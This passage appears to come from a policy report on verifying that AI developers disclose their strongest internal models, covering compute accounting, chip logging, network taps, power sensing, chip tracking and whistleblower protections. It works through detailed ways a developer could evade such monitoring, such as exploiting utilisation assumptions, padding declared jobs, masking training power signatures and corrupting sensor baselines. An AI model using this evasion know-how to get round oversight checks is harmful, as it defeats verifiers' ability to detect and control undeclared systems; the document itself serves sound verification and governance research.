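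A matched evaluation can compare only the models that the verifier knows about. Suppose the register lists K6 and K7, and a test with 4,000 tasks correctly shows that K7, the shared model, is the better of the two. If a dozen researchers at the firm are using a stronger, undeclared K8, outsiders still don't have the firm's best model. More tasks or better elicitation wouldn't reveal K8, but finding computing time that doesn't match any declared job might.

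## Accounting for all of a firm's computing power

The developer would have needed thousands of chips for weeks to train the undeclared K8, and it could have used those chips for other work. Baker and colleagues proposed compute accounting as the method for completeness checks. With it, a verifier can look for the missing chip time without knowing anything about the model.

### Drawing up the account

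The verifier lists every AI chip the firm controls, estimates how much work the chips could have done in a given period, subtracts the declared jobs and investigates the remainder. The estimate is

$$C = N \times F \times u \times t,$$

where $N$ is the number of chips, $F$ is the peak speed of one chip, $u$ is utilisation (the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice) and $t$ is the time in seconds. Take a firm with 100,000 chips that each have a peak speed of $10^{15}$ FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, they can do

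$$10^5 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 7.8 \times 10^6 \approx 3.1 \times 10^{26}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

The account for that quarter might look like this, with invented figures:

| Entry | Compute ($10^{25}$ FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Work the chips could have done | 31.1 |
| Declared pretraining | 14.0 |
| Declared post-training | 5.0 |
| Answers to customers | 7.0 |
| Answers to staff and automated systems | 1.5 |
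| Experiments and tests | 1.2 |
| Unexplained | 2.4 |

The unexplained $2.4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP could come from a hidden training run, but it could also come from idle chips, jobs that crashed and had to restart, or a poor estimate of utilisation. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier with ambiguous evidence should first ask the firm for an explanation. If the answer isn't good enough, the verifier could investigate particular jobs, demand closer monitoring of one site, or ask the firm to pause some of its clusters.

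Even a complete account of a developer's computing power shows only that the developer has given every job a name. The developer could list K8's training as "experiment 212" and never mention that the experiment produced its best model. The developer should therefore have to state which checkpoints each large job produced, and the verifier should test some of them against the shared model.

### What fits inside the margin of error

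A 5% error in the estimate of total work is about $1.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. That is as much as 5,000 chips could do in the whole quarter, and more than the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP.

A new frontier model would still be hard to hide. Pretraining K7, the model in the sample register entry, took $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, which is more than this firm's entire output for the quarter. Post-training took another $0.5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, or 16% of the quarter's output, so it should be detectable too.

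Smaller jobs may go unnoticed. A post-training run of $10^{24}$ FLOP would take 0.3% of the quarter's work, or about 320 chips, and would not show up in the account. Distilling a model can take just as little computing power. This is less of a worry when the larger model is already shared, because the copy is usually weaker, but a firm could also distil a hidden model to get a version that needs less computing power to run.

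The error grows with the size of the firm. For a firm with a million chips, a 5% error is $1.6 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, enough to train a new model above California's threshold of $10^{26}$.

Most of this error comes from utilisation. If the verifier's estimates were off by a random 5% for each chip, the errors would largely cancel, leaving an error of about 0.02% in the total for 100,000 chips. But a wrong assumption about utilisation pushes the estimate for every chip in the same direction. According to Baker and colleagues, utilisation can be anywhere from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, hardware and software.

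A developer could exploit this by running its jobs more efficiently than the verifier expects. Suppose the verifier assumes 40% utilization but the firm has secretly reached 50%. The firm declares jobs worth $3.1 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, which would take the full 90 days at 40%, and finishes them in 72. It can use the whole cluster for the remaining 18 days to do another $7.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, more than K7's post-training, without leaving a gap in the account.

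If the verifier assumes the highest utilisation anyone could achieve, an honest firm with ordinary engineers won't be able to explain all its chip time. Baker and colleagues propose modelling the best rate achievable in practice and helping firms reach it. A regulator might be able to offer that help, but a rival developer or state is unlikely to, since it would be making its competitor's training cheaper.

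### Catching a hidden model by its use

A hidden model also needs computing power whenever someone uses it. A language model does roughly two operations per weight for each token, so one with 405 billion weights, the size of the largest Llama 3.1, does about $8.1 \times 10^{11}$ FLOP per token. Chips often run at lower utilisation when they answer requests than when they train, because they spend much of the time waiting for data from memory. The last column assumes 10%, again for a firm with 100,000 chips:

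| Who uses the hidden model | Tokens a day | Share of the firm's FLOP | Share of its chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 researchers, 20 million tokens each | 240 million | 0.006% | 0.02% |
| 5,000 employees, 20 million tokens each | 100 billion | 2.3% | 9% |
| 100,000 AI agents, 50 tokens a second each | 432 billion | 10% | 41% |

The use of a hidden model is therefore easier to catch than a small post-training run, but only if the firm relies on the model heavily. The verifier would do better to count chip-hours than operations. At this low utilisation, the FLOP used by 5,000 employees running the hidden model would fall within a 5% error, but they would occupy about 9,400 chips that the firm couldn't explain. Use also goes on for months, giving the verifier many chances to notice it, whereas a training run may be over before the first audit.

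A dozen researchers need only about 22 chips, too few for any realistic account of the firm's computing power to reveal. The developer could also record K8's answers as K7's. The totals would then be correct, and the verifier would have to rerun a sample of the answers with K7's registered weights to detect the substitution.

### Logs built into the chips

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each meant to catch a violation by itself. Three depend on people: whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies, and interviews with staff. The other three measure the computing, using security features in the chips, taps on the network, and sensors for physical quantities such as power.

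Chips could keep their own logs. Each chip would start only with approved system software. For every job, this software would sign a certificate recording the code, data and model used. A dishonest developer might delete the certificates for K8. To detect this, the chip could keep a count of its certificates in storage that nobody can reset, and the verifier would compare that count with the number of certificates it received.

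Of the three technical layers, this one gives the most detailed view, because the software can inspect the code and data directly instead of inferring them from outside, and the verifier no longer has to guess utilisation. The sealed enclosures that Petrie and colleagues propose could also combine the logs of many chips into one signed claim, for example that a model took less than a certain number of FLOP to train, without revealing the exact figure. Such a claim would suit a treaty that caps training compute, but it's less useful for a sharing duty, since a firm's best model may have needed less compute than the one it shares.

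Some of the necessary security features are already common in AI chips, but they aren't secure enough. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who used a laptop in 2020 to break an Intel security module with a high security certification. Manufacturers usually can't fix hardware flaws after production, and replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

The logging software would also have to be hard to evade. A developer could disguise a model's weights as another kind of data, so the software would need to recognise disguised weights. The developer could also connect a few chips that don't keep logs to a cluster of chips that do, so the chips would need a way to check each other.

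### Taps on the network

Chips that train a model together exchange huge amounts of data. A tap on the cables between them could record random samples of this data, and the verifier could use a separate, secure machine to check whether the samples fit the jobs the firm declared.

Taps between individual chips would capture the most data. But those connections carry terabytes per second and use proprietary designs, so manufacturers would have to modify some of their most advanced hardware. Taps between servers are more practical, at around 100 gigabytes per second, though they miss whatever happens inside each server. One such tap would still fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds if it kept everything. Encryption can also make the recordings useless unless the developer provides the keys. The analysis is the hardest part, because nobody yet has a method for proving from samples of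 this traffic that a cluster ran only the declared program.

Scher and Thiergart favour a cruder method that limits the amount of traffic without interpreting it. The verifier would let groups of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but give each group an outside connection that is fast enough for text and too slow for the updates that chips exchange when they train a large model together. This could stop a firm from secretly using its customer-service chips for a pretraining run. But each group could still do about $4 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP of fine-tuning in a quarter, or answer requests with a hidden model.

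Taps could also go at the edge of the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that hashes everything entering or leaving, including traffic on the company's internal links to other sites. The verifier receives only the hashes. The verifier later picks some at random, and the developer must produce the original data and show, in a secure facility, that it came from declared work. If the developer has misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

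The device also removes ways to hide secret messages, such as in the exact timing of data packets or in unused fields in their headers. Both sides can monitor it through optical splitters, so neither has to trust a processor that the other controls. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

For a sharing duty, this might be the most useful place for a tap. If an employee used K8 from an office, its answers would have to leave the data centre, and no declared model would reproduce them. But the tap can't detect work that stays inside. K8 could run experiments in the data centre for a month and send out only a short summary. The design also assumes that someone guards the building against hidden cables and transmitters.

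### Power sensors and repeated jobs

Every operation uses energy, and a verifier can measure a data centre's power supply without trusting the firm's chips or software. But the energy per operation varies a lot. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that operations on an Nvidia A100 chip used from 0.8 picojoules, for low-precision arithmetic on zeros, to 19.5 picojoules, for high-precision arithmetic on numbers chosen to maximise energy use.

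A developer could therefore do its declared work cheaply and spend the energy it saved on hidden work. Let $h$ be the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work takes up. The most hidden work that the power meter can't rule out, as a share of the same capacity, is

$$\beta = \min\left(h\,\frac{r_{\text{high}} - r_{\text{low}}}{r_{\text{hidden}}} + b,\ (1-h)\,\gamma\right).$$

The first expression is the limit set by energy. Here $r_{\text{high}}$ and $r_{\text{low}}$ are the highest and lowest plausible energy per declared operation, $r_{\text{hidden}}$ is the lowest energy per hidden operation, and $b$ allows for uncertainty about how much power the machine uses when idle. The second expression is the limit set by time, where $\gamma$ is how much faster the hidden operations run than the declared ones.

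Suppose the verifier has confirmed that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, which narrows its energy use to between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation. Hidden 8-bit operations use at least 0.51 picojoules each and run twice as fast, and $b$ is about 0.26. If the declared work fills 42% of capacity, the energy limit is $0.42 \times 1.09 / 0.51 + 0.26 \approx 1.16$ and the time limit is $0.58 \times 2 = 1.16$. In this worst case, the developer could hide about 1.16 times as many operations as the machine could have done at 16-bit precision in the whole period.

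The worst case assumes that the developer can reach every favourable extreme at once, which may not be possible. But Kimpson and colleagues constructed a schedule that hid at least 0.41. The strictest additional checks, which included repeating the declared work under the observed conditions, lowered the bound to 0.059. If that bound held for the firm with 100,000 chips, whose peak capacity for the quarter is $7.8 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, the firm could still hide $4.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, nearly as much as K7's post-training used.

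Power use can also reveal what kind of work the chips are doing. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, developed a method that follows this rhythm even as it drifts, using only one meter for the whole site, sampled twice a second. It detected at least 96% of training runs that nobody had tried to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

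They then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. The most effective was to vary the amount of work in each step, which concealed training in up to 73% of five-minute windows. Over a full day, the detection method still caught 87% of these runs. In a small-scale test, a model trained this way also needed 93% more compute to perform equally well. These detection rates come from simulated power data, and data from a real facility may be noisier. A developer could also smooth out its power use with batteries, so the verifier would then have to put the meter between the batteries and the chips.

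A bigger limitation for a sharing duty is that AI developers train models all the time, which the duty doesn't forbid. A meter that detects training can't distinguish K8's run from a declared one, so the method would mainly help at sites where the firm claims only to answer requests.

A verifier can use a sensor on each chip to compare the chip's activity with recordings of the declared work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200. The software had only recordings of permitted work for comparison. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden between periods of declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At the same rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so a verifier would have to wait for many chips to show the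 same anomaly.

This method fails if the developer corrupts the recordings used to set the alarm threshold. Kimpson set the threshold from recordings of about 28 minutes of permitted work. When Kimpson mixed 90 seconds of training into them, the software no longer detected one form of hidden training. It also raised fewer alarms on declared work, so the verifier would have had no sign that anything was wrong. Kimpson also tested only training hidden behind inference. Running K8 might look almost the same as running K7, since both are inference.

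The verifier therefore has to both use sensors and rerun the declared jobs. The sensors estimate how much computing the chips did, and the reruns show whether the declared jobs produced the results the firm claims. Baker and colleagues think the sensors could be fairly simple and that data centres could add them to existing equipment. But keeping the margin of error small might require a sensor for every chip, or millions in all, and the verifier would need its own secure cluster for the reruns.

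### Declared jobs that overstate their compute

A developer can also balance the account by overstating how much computing its declared jobs used. Suppose it runs an evaluation that takes $10^{25}$ FLOP and declares that it ran the same evaluation five times. It now has $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP for hidden work. If the verifier repeats any of the five, the result will match, because the developer did run the evaluation once.

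If the developer reports the same work more than once, the verifier can catch this by looking for duplicates. Baker and colleagues describe two subtler tricks. The developer might use a much smaller model to predict a large model's answers, then claim to have run the large one. The verifier can detect this by asking for the large model's intermediate values as well as its answers. The developer might also submit code full of pointless calculations that it skipped when it ran the job. Baker and colleagues consider this the hardest trick to counter, because the verifier would have to find the useless parts in a very large program, and honest developers' research code can be wasteful too.

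It may help to check whether a model is as capable as its declared training compute would predict. Models usually improve by a fairly predictable amount with more training compute. If the developer declares a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP and the model is no better than one that took half as much, the developer may have used the other half for something else. This is only a reason to look more closely, because training runs also fail for innocent reasons.

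### Chips missing from the list

All of these methods measure chips that the verifier knows about, so a developer could train K8 in a data centre that isn't on the list. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced can be traced to the company that owns them. Many of the other 4.5 million are probably traceable too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

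A site with the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips would be hard to hide, though the paper doesn't rule it out. A smaller site would be easier to hide. With 10,000 chips of the kind in the worked example, a firm could repeat K7's post-training in about 145 days. Those chips would cost $300 million at $30,000 each, so an auditor might find the purchase in the firm's accounts even if nobody found the building.

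Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips. Developers are also getting better at training one model across several sites, so a firm may not need one large, conspicuous building. Inspectors would count the existing chips and use cameras or visits to make sure that none were removed. How quickly new chips respond to servers around the world could also show roughly where they are. Older chips are the main difficulty, because many changed hands before anyone was tracking them.

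Renting is easier than building. At $2 an hour per chip, a rate Baker and colleagues use in one of their calculations, 16,000 chips for 90 days would cost about $70 million. That would be enough computing power for K7's post-training, and a developer could rent the chips through a subsidiary or a friendly company.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses "know your customer" rules, like those for banks, which would require cloud companies to check who their large customers are, who owns them and what they want the chips for. The verifier could compare the cloud companies' records with the developer's own list of rentals, so a false entry would go undetected only if both companies lied. These rules work only where governments enforce them, and a developer could look for a cloud company in a country that doesn't enforce them.

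### What nuclear inspectors learned in Iraq

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps similar accounts of uranium and plutonium. For each part of a nuclear plant, inspectors calculate

$$\text{MUF} = \text{opening stock} + \text{receipts} - \text{shipments} - \text{closing stock}.$$

MUF, or "material unaccounted for", is rarely zero, because measurements are imprecise and some material sticks to the equipment. Inspectors therefore check whether it is larger than these causes can explain. As with computing power, the largest sites are the hardest to check. A big reprocessing plant separates about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, so a 1% error is 80 kilograms, ten times the amount the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. For this reason, inspectors also use seals and cameras.

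Nuclear inspectors can stop a plant and measure what is there, but nobody can measure last month's computing that way. A chip that spent March training K8 looks the same in April as one that sat idle, and a training run leaves nothing comparable to the uranium particles that inspectors can find by wiping surfaces at an enrichment plant. The logs or sensors therefore have to be in place before the work begins.

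Before 1991, the IAEA mostly checked that the nuclear material a country had declared was where it was supposed to be. Iraq had agreed to these inspections, and they turned up no serious problem. After the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place in buildings at Tuwaitha, a site inspectors had visited regularly, but they had no routine access to those buildings.

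In 1997, the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, which countries can adopt alongside their existing agreements. It requires them to declare more of their nuclear activities, lets inspectors visit more places at short notice, and allows inspectors to collect environmental samples at locations away from declared material. Inspectors now look for undeclared activities as well as check declared ones. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has also often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies.

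Iraq passed the checks on its declared material for years, and a developer could similarly pass every identity check while its staff used K8. A verifier would need rights like those in the Additional Protocol, such as access to other buildings on the same site and to records of chip purchases and electricity use. Baker and colleagues also propose that inspectors compare new data centres with their plans during construction to check for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does with nuclear plants.

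### The dispute over monitoring data centres

Supporters of internal model transparency would avoid nearly all of this work, because they would have the verifier check only an API.

If a developer had to share a model only once it was widely used inside the firm, an API check combined with reports from staff might be enough. Asking 5,000 employees which models they use would be much cheaper than putting sensors on 100,000 chips.

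But a duty that begins when a model is first used for real work applies even if only a dozen researchers use K8. In that case, an API check won't find K8, and monitoring the data centres probably won't either, unless K8 required a large new training run.

Monitoring makes much more difference if the firm's automated systems use K8. If 100,000 agents ran experiments on it around the clock, perhaps only a few employees would know which model the agents were using, and the API would still serve K7 to outsiders, as declared. But the agents would occupy about 41% of the firm's chips, and even a rough account of its computing would reveal that much unexplained work. The developer would have to disguise the work as a declared model's, and rerunning a sample of the answers could expose the disguise.

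The proposal is mainly concerned with automated AI research, which an API check alone would miss. Even according to the case for the proposal, enforcing any rule on internal models would take much more technical capacity than the US government has.

A domestic regulator could start without new hardware. Cloud companies already record who uses their chips and for how long, to bill customers and detect fraud. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an assessment that using such data for oversight is highly feasible. The regulator could require developers to keep the same records for their own chips, and could then compare these with the register. Developers could falsify the records, so two rival states would probably also insist on taps and sensors, most of which still need years of development.

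## Reports from insiders and traces in public

Every audit of the firm's computing power may miss a dozen researchers running K8 on 22 chips, but the researchers know which model they are using, and so do other people at the firm. Engineers collect the training data, keep the cluster running and restart jobs that crash. Others test each checkpoint, build the software that serves the model, guard the weights and approve the spending. LawAI's legal analysis *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that developers also often hire contractors to attack models to find weaknesses.

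Even a short report from one of these people can be valuable because it narrows the verifier's search. If an employee reports that one team has used an undeclared checkpoint since 3 March and names the server, an inspector only has to examine that server.

### The chance that someone reports

Suppose $n$ people know about a hidden model, and each of them reports it with probability $p$, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them stay silent is $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one report is

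$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

Nobody has measured $p$ for AI developers. The table shows the result for two guesses:

| People who know | Chance of a report if $p$ = 0.5% | Chance of a report if $p$ = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 18% |
| 50 | 22% | 64% |
| 140 | 50% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 99% | Almost 100% |

Based on these figures, a firm could hardly hide a model that its whole staff used, but it would have a good chance of hiding one that only ten people knew about.

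The report also has to come in time. If each person has a 2% chance of reporting within a year, the chance that at least one of 50 people reports within two months is only about 16%. Internal models have been roughly two months ahead of public ones, so the report might arrive after the firm has got most of the benefit of its lead.

The formula is too optimistic, mainly because colleagues don't decide independently. They have the same managers, hear the same arguments and see what happens to anyone who complains. Suppose there is an 80% chance that staff broadly accept the secrecy and nobody reports it, and a 20% chance that they resent it and each person has a 10% chance of reporting it. The average is still 2% per person, but the chance of a report from 50 people falls from 64% to 20%. Adding more people barely helps, because even 1,000 people who accept the secrecy will say nothing.

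Silence from staff is therefore weak evidence that a firm has no hidden model. Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 10% chance that a firm has a hidden model known to 50 people, and then hears nothing. The estimate should fall to about 4% if the 50 people decide independently whether to report it, but only to about 8% if their decisions are correlated as in the example.

Staff may have good reasons to accept the secrecy. Mills found that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their firms can safely release the strongest internal models. Employees with that view might not want rivals to have such a model either, so they might not report that their firm broke a duty to share it. Others wanted their companies to stop training new models, and they might report a hidden model because it alarmed them. Fear of the models could therefore raise $p$ for some employees and lower it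 for others.

A firm can also reduce the chance of a report by limiting how many people know about the model. The $n$ in the formula is the number of people who know both that the model is better than the shared one and that the firm hasn't declared it. A technician who restarts "experiment 212" sees a large job but has no reason to find it suspicious. If 50 people work on the model but only ten see its test scores, the chance of a report falls from 64% to 18%. Letting staff read the register would help, because more of them could notice that a model was missing. But as automated systems take over more of the training and testing, fewer people may be involved.

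Money and contracts can make people less willing to speak. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 and risked losing nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, signed an open letter complaining that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns.

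Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes among their six layers of verification. They consider these programmes relatively simple and ready to use, because precedents exist and the programmes don't require inventing new hardware. They are unsure how well the programmes would work, because that depends on how many accomplices a cheater needs and how loyal they are.

### Whom the law protects

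Whether an employee could safely report K8 depends on where they work. California protects some reports under SB 53 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). The EU runs a reporting channel (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). At the federal level, the United States has only a bill, the Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

| | California's SB 53 | EU reporting tool | US federal bill |
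|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Employees who handle the risk of serious incidents; other employees have the state's general whistleblower law | Anyone with a professional connection to the developer | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they may report | Catastrophic risks and breaches of the act | Breaches of the AI Act and other harmful practices | Breaches of federal law, neglected dangers and security lapses |
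| Who receives reports | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers | EU AI Office | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers |
| Status | In force | Open since November 2025 | Still a proposal in August 2026 |
| Does hiding a better model count? | Only if it breaks another duty | Only if it breaks another duty | Only if it breaks another federal law or creates a danger |

All three entries in the last row arise because no law yet requires a developer to share its best model, so withholding K8 is not in itself a violation.

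### California

SB 53 gives special protection to "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a danger even if the firm has broken no law, but the danger must meet the act's high threshold for catastrophic risk. A secret lead over rivals would not meet it. LawAI notes that the definition of a covered employee is unclear. It could include everyone who works on information security, or only a few members of the safety team.

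California's general whistleblower law also protects every employee in the state who reports a violation of any law to a government agency. An employee who wanted to report K8 today would have to connect it to an existing duty. For example, the firm might have assessed the catastrophic risks of using K8 internally and then left that assessment out of the summaries it must send to the state. If California adopted a sharing duty, the legislature wouldn't have to write new protections for employees who reported a breach, because the general law would cover them, though it would still leave out contractors.

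The protection has some force in court because, once a covered employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. This burden of proof matters because outsiders can rarely establish a firm's motive. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections, and almost nobody outside could prove otherwise.

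The penalties are much weaker. LawAI says the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is negligible for a company with revenue above $500 million. However, an employee can also sue for damages.

SB 53 requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to each person who uses it, and show the reports to directors every quarter. The firm may still be able to work out who wrote a report, especially if only a dozen people know about K8, and the law doesn't explicitly forbid it to try.

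SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect an employee who goes to the press. It also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body, which could matter if the hidden model was built for the government. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymised yearly report on covered employees' disclosures, which may show the public whether anyone uses these protections.

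New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, according to Kwon and Casper. The state's general whistleblower law partly makes up for this, because it protects people who report a significant danger to even one person.

### The European Union

The EU's tool is open to more people. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies as people who can use it. They can write in any official EU language, attach documents, and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox without giving their names.

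AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) explains how the AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models, handles reports. AIWI helps AI workers find legal advice and gave the office limited input on the channel's policies. Three staff members receive all reports and need the whistleblower's consent to pass on identifying details. The office aims to acknowledge a report within seven days and give the result of its investigation within three months, or six at most. That may be too slow to enforce a sharing duty, since a firm could use K8 and replace it with a better model before the office finished.

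People who work outside the EU can use the Commission's whistleblower tool, but EU law won't protect them from retaliation, which is a serious gap when the developer is American. People with contracts under EU law were due to gain protection for reports about the AI Act on 2 August 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025).

Hiding K8 could break the AI Act if the developer failed to notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk, but lawyers dispute whether the act covers purely internal models. The employee wouldn't have to settle that question before reporting, because the EU's whistleblower rules require only reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and may show a violation. The AI Office also invites reports on anything that could endanger "public trust", so it would probably read one about K8. But if the developer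 had broken no rule, the office would have no obvious power to act.

### The federal bill

The US bill would protect more people than SB 53 and has no threshold of 50 deaths or injuries. It would cover reports of any violation of federal law connected with AI, and of any failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Someone who lost a job for reporting could get it back, with double back pay, damages and legal costs. The employee would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to a federal court if the department took more than 180 days. No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into arbitration first.

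Congress had not passed the bill by August 2026. wtfvote.us' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists referral to a Senate committee on 15 May 2025 as the last step. The bill has support outside Congress, including a letter from 22 groups (the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). In June 2026, Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the best chance of a vote. They also mention a rival draft, the Great American AI Act, with its own protections.

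If Congress passed both this bill and a sharing duty, a report about K8 would automatically qualify for protection, because hiding the model would violate federal law. An employee reporting a breach of a voluntary promise, such as the White House accord, could rely only on the "danger" clause and would have to argue that one firm's secret lead threatened national security. That argument might draw on Forethought's worry about coups, but few people would want to risk their career on a court accepting it.

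A reward would give employees something to gain from reporting, whereas protection from retaliation only limits what they can lose. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects in large cases. But New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, so even a 30% reward would be only $300,000, far less than the equity Kokotajlo risked. Rewards would help enforce a sharing duty only if the fines were much larger.

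### Asking staff directly

A verifier can also interview employees instead of waiting for someone to come forward. Baker and colleagues treat interviews as a separate layer of verification, because inconsistent answers can reveal a violation even if nobody confesses. Their main doubt is whether accomplices can lie without being caught.

The choice of employees matters more than the number of interviews. Suppose 12 of a firm's 5,000 employees know about K8. If the verifier interviews 100 employees at random, the chance of meeting at least one of the 12 is about 22%. If all 12 belong to a group of 150 people who design and run training, interviewing 30 people from that group raises the chance to 94%. The verifier therefore has to be the one who chooses whom to interview. OpenAI lets Apollo Research's assessors talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved, and a firm with such a rule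 could keep all 12 away from the verifier.

Meeting one of them is not enough if that person lies, but narrow factual questions make lying harder. The verifier can ask which model wrote the code an employee submitted on Tuesday, then compare the answer with access logs and with what colleagues say in separate interviews. A broad question, such as whether the firm has a hidden model, is easier to answer with a rehearsed denial. An honest employee who doesn't know about the register might name K8 without realising it was secret.

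### Safeguards against abuse

Insiders' reports can also do harm. Baker and colleagues warn that unrestrained verification could expose sensitive information, slow innovation and concentrate power in whoever runs it. Whistleblower programmes should therefore be narrow and keep reports from the public. Under a sharing duty, an employee might be allowed to tell the verifier that a model is missing from the register, when staff started using it and where it runs, but not how the firm trained it.

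They also propose safeguards for the whole system. The verifier should use technology that checks a claim without revealing the data behind it, and should oversee only large-scale computing. If a verification method could also be used for enforcement, several parties should have to approve any action. This approval requirement would help guard against false tips, which a rival might encourage to get inspectors into a competitor's offices. One anonymous message could justify a confidential inspection of a server, but a fine or forced release should require stronger evidence and a second body's consent.

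Limiting oversight to large-scale computing suits a sharing duty less well, because a small post-training run might turn a declared model into K8. It would make sense to keep that limit for sensors and taps but accept reports about any model that staff use for real work.

When states verify each other's compliance, the main threat to a whistleblower may be their own government. American law can't protect an engineer in China who reports a model that the Chinese government wants to hide, nor can Chinese law protect an engineer in the same position in America. Baker and colleagues discuss how to protect whistleblowers from state suppression, and they include national intelligence agencies as another layer of verification. An agency can look for a hidden model without the other state's consent by recruiting people, intercepting messages or breaking into computers. But third parties can't easily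 check what it finds. A government that learned about K8 from a spy, for example, might be unable to prove it without exposing the spy.

Interviews could become abusive too. Better lie detectors might make them more reliable, but a government with that technology could use it for many other purposes.

### More than two dozen sources

The best evidence that knowledge of internal models gets out is an Axios article of 24 November 2026, for which Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to these sources, both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than any they had offered the public. Some people in the companies and the wider research community were debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally.

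The number of sources makes it unlikely that the central claim was one person's exaggeration or misunderstanding. Neither company denied it in the comments that Mills quotes. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company is responsible for its own use of models.

A verifier would need much more than this. The article contains no test scores or other measurements, so "far more powerful" could mean a lead of a few points on an index or a whole generation. It gives no names or dates that a verifier could check against a register. The sources were anonymous, so nobody else can question them or find out how many had used the models and how many had only heard about them.

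The article also does not show that staff would expose a model their company was determined to hide. The sources wanted to talk about safety, and both companies had already publicly shown what their unreleased models could do, which made those models easier to discuss than one a company denies having.

Two dozen sources may also be a small share of the people who knew. If 5,000 employees across the two companies knew about these models, 24 would be about 0.5% of them. If $p$, the chance that any one person talks, is 0.5%, a secret shared by a dozen people would get out about 6% of the time. This is only a rough estimate, since some people may have wanted to talk but never met a journalist, and others might talk to a journalist but never to a regulator.

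### Results from unreleased models

Sometimes a developer reveals a stronger model by showing what it can do. In late 2026, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had gone unproven for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems, and OpenAI's chart of log-perplexity included an internal model ahead of its public ones.

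A published proof is harder to dismiss than an anonymous source, because anyone with the right training can check it. If a developer publishes a proof on 1 November and credits an unreleased model, the model existed by then, and the verifier can ask for its entry in the register.

The result doesn't show how much better the model is, or whether it is better at anything else. The developer might have used a model specialised in mathematics, or far more inference compute than any customer could afford. Suppose the shared model has a 1% chance of proving a certain theorem on each attempt. In 300 attempts, it has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A developer that ran this model 300 times and published the one success would seem to have a much stronger model than a customer who tried five times. Developers should therefore have to state how many attempts they made, how much compute they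 used and how much help people gave.

The verifier could then give the shared model the same problem under the same conditions. The model has to run without internet access and with weights that the firm froze before the proof came out, or it might repeat the published answer. New problems of similar difficulty would be better, if mathematicians can supply them.

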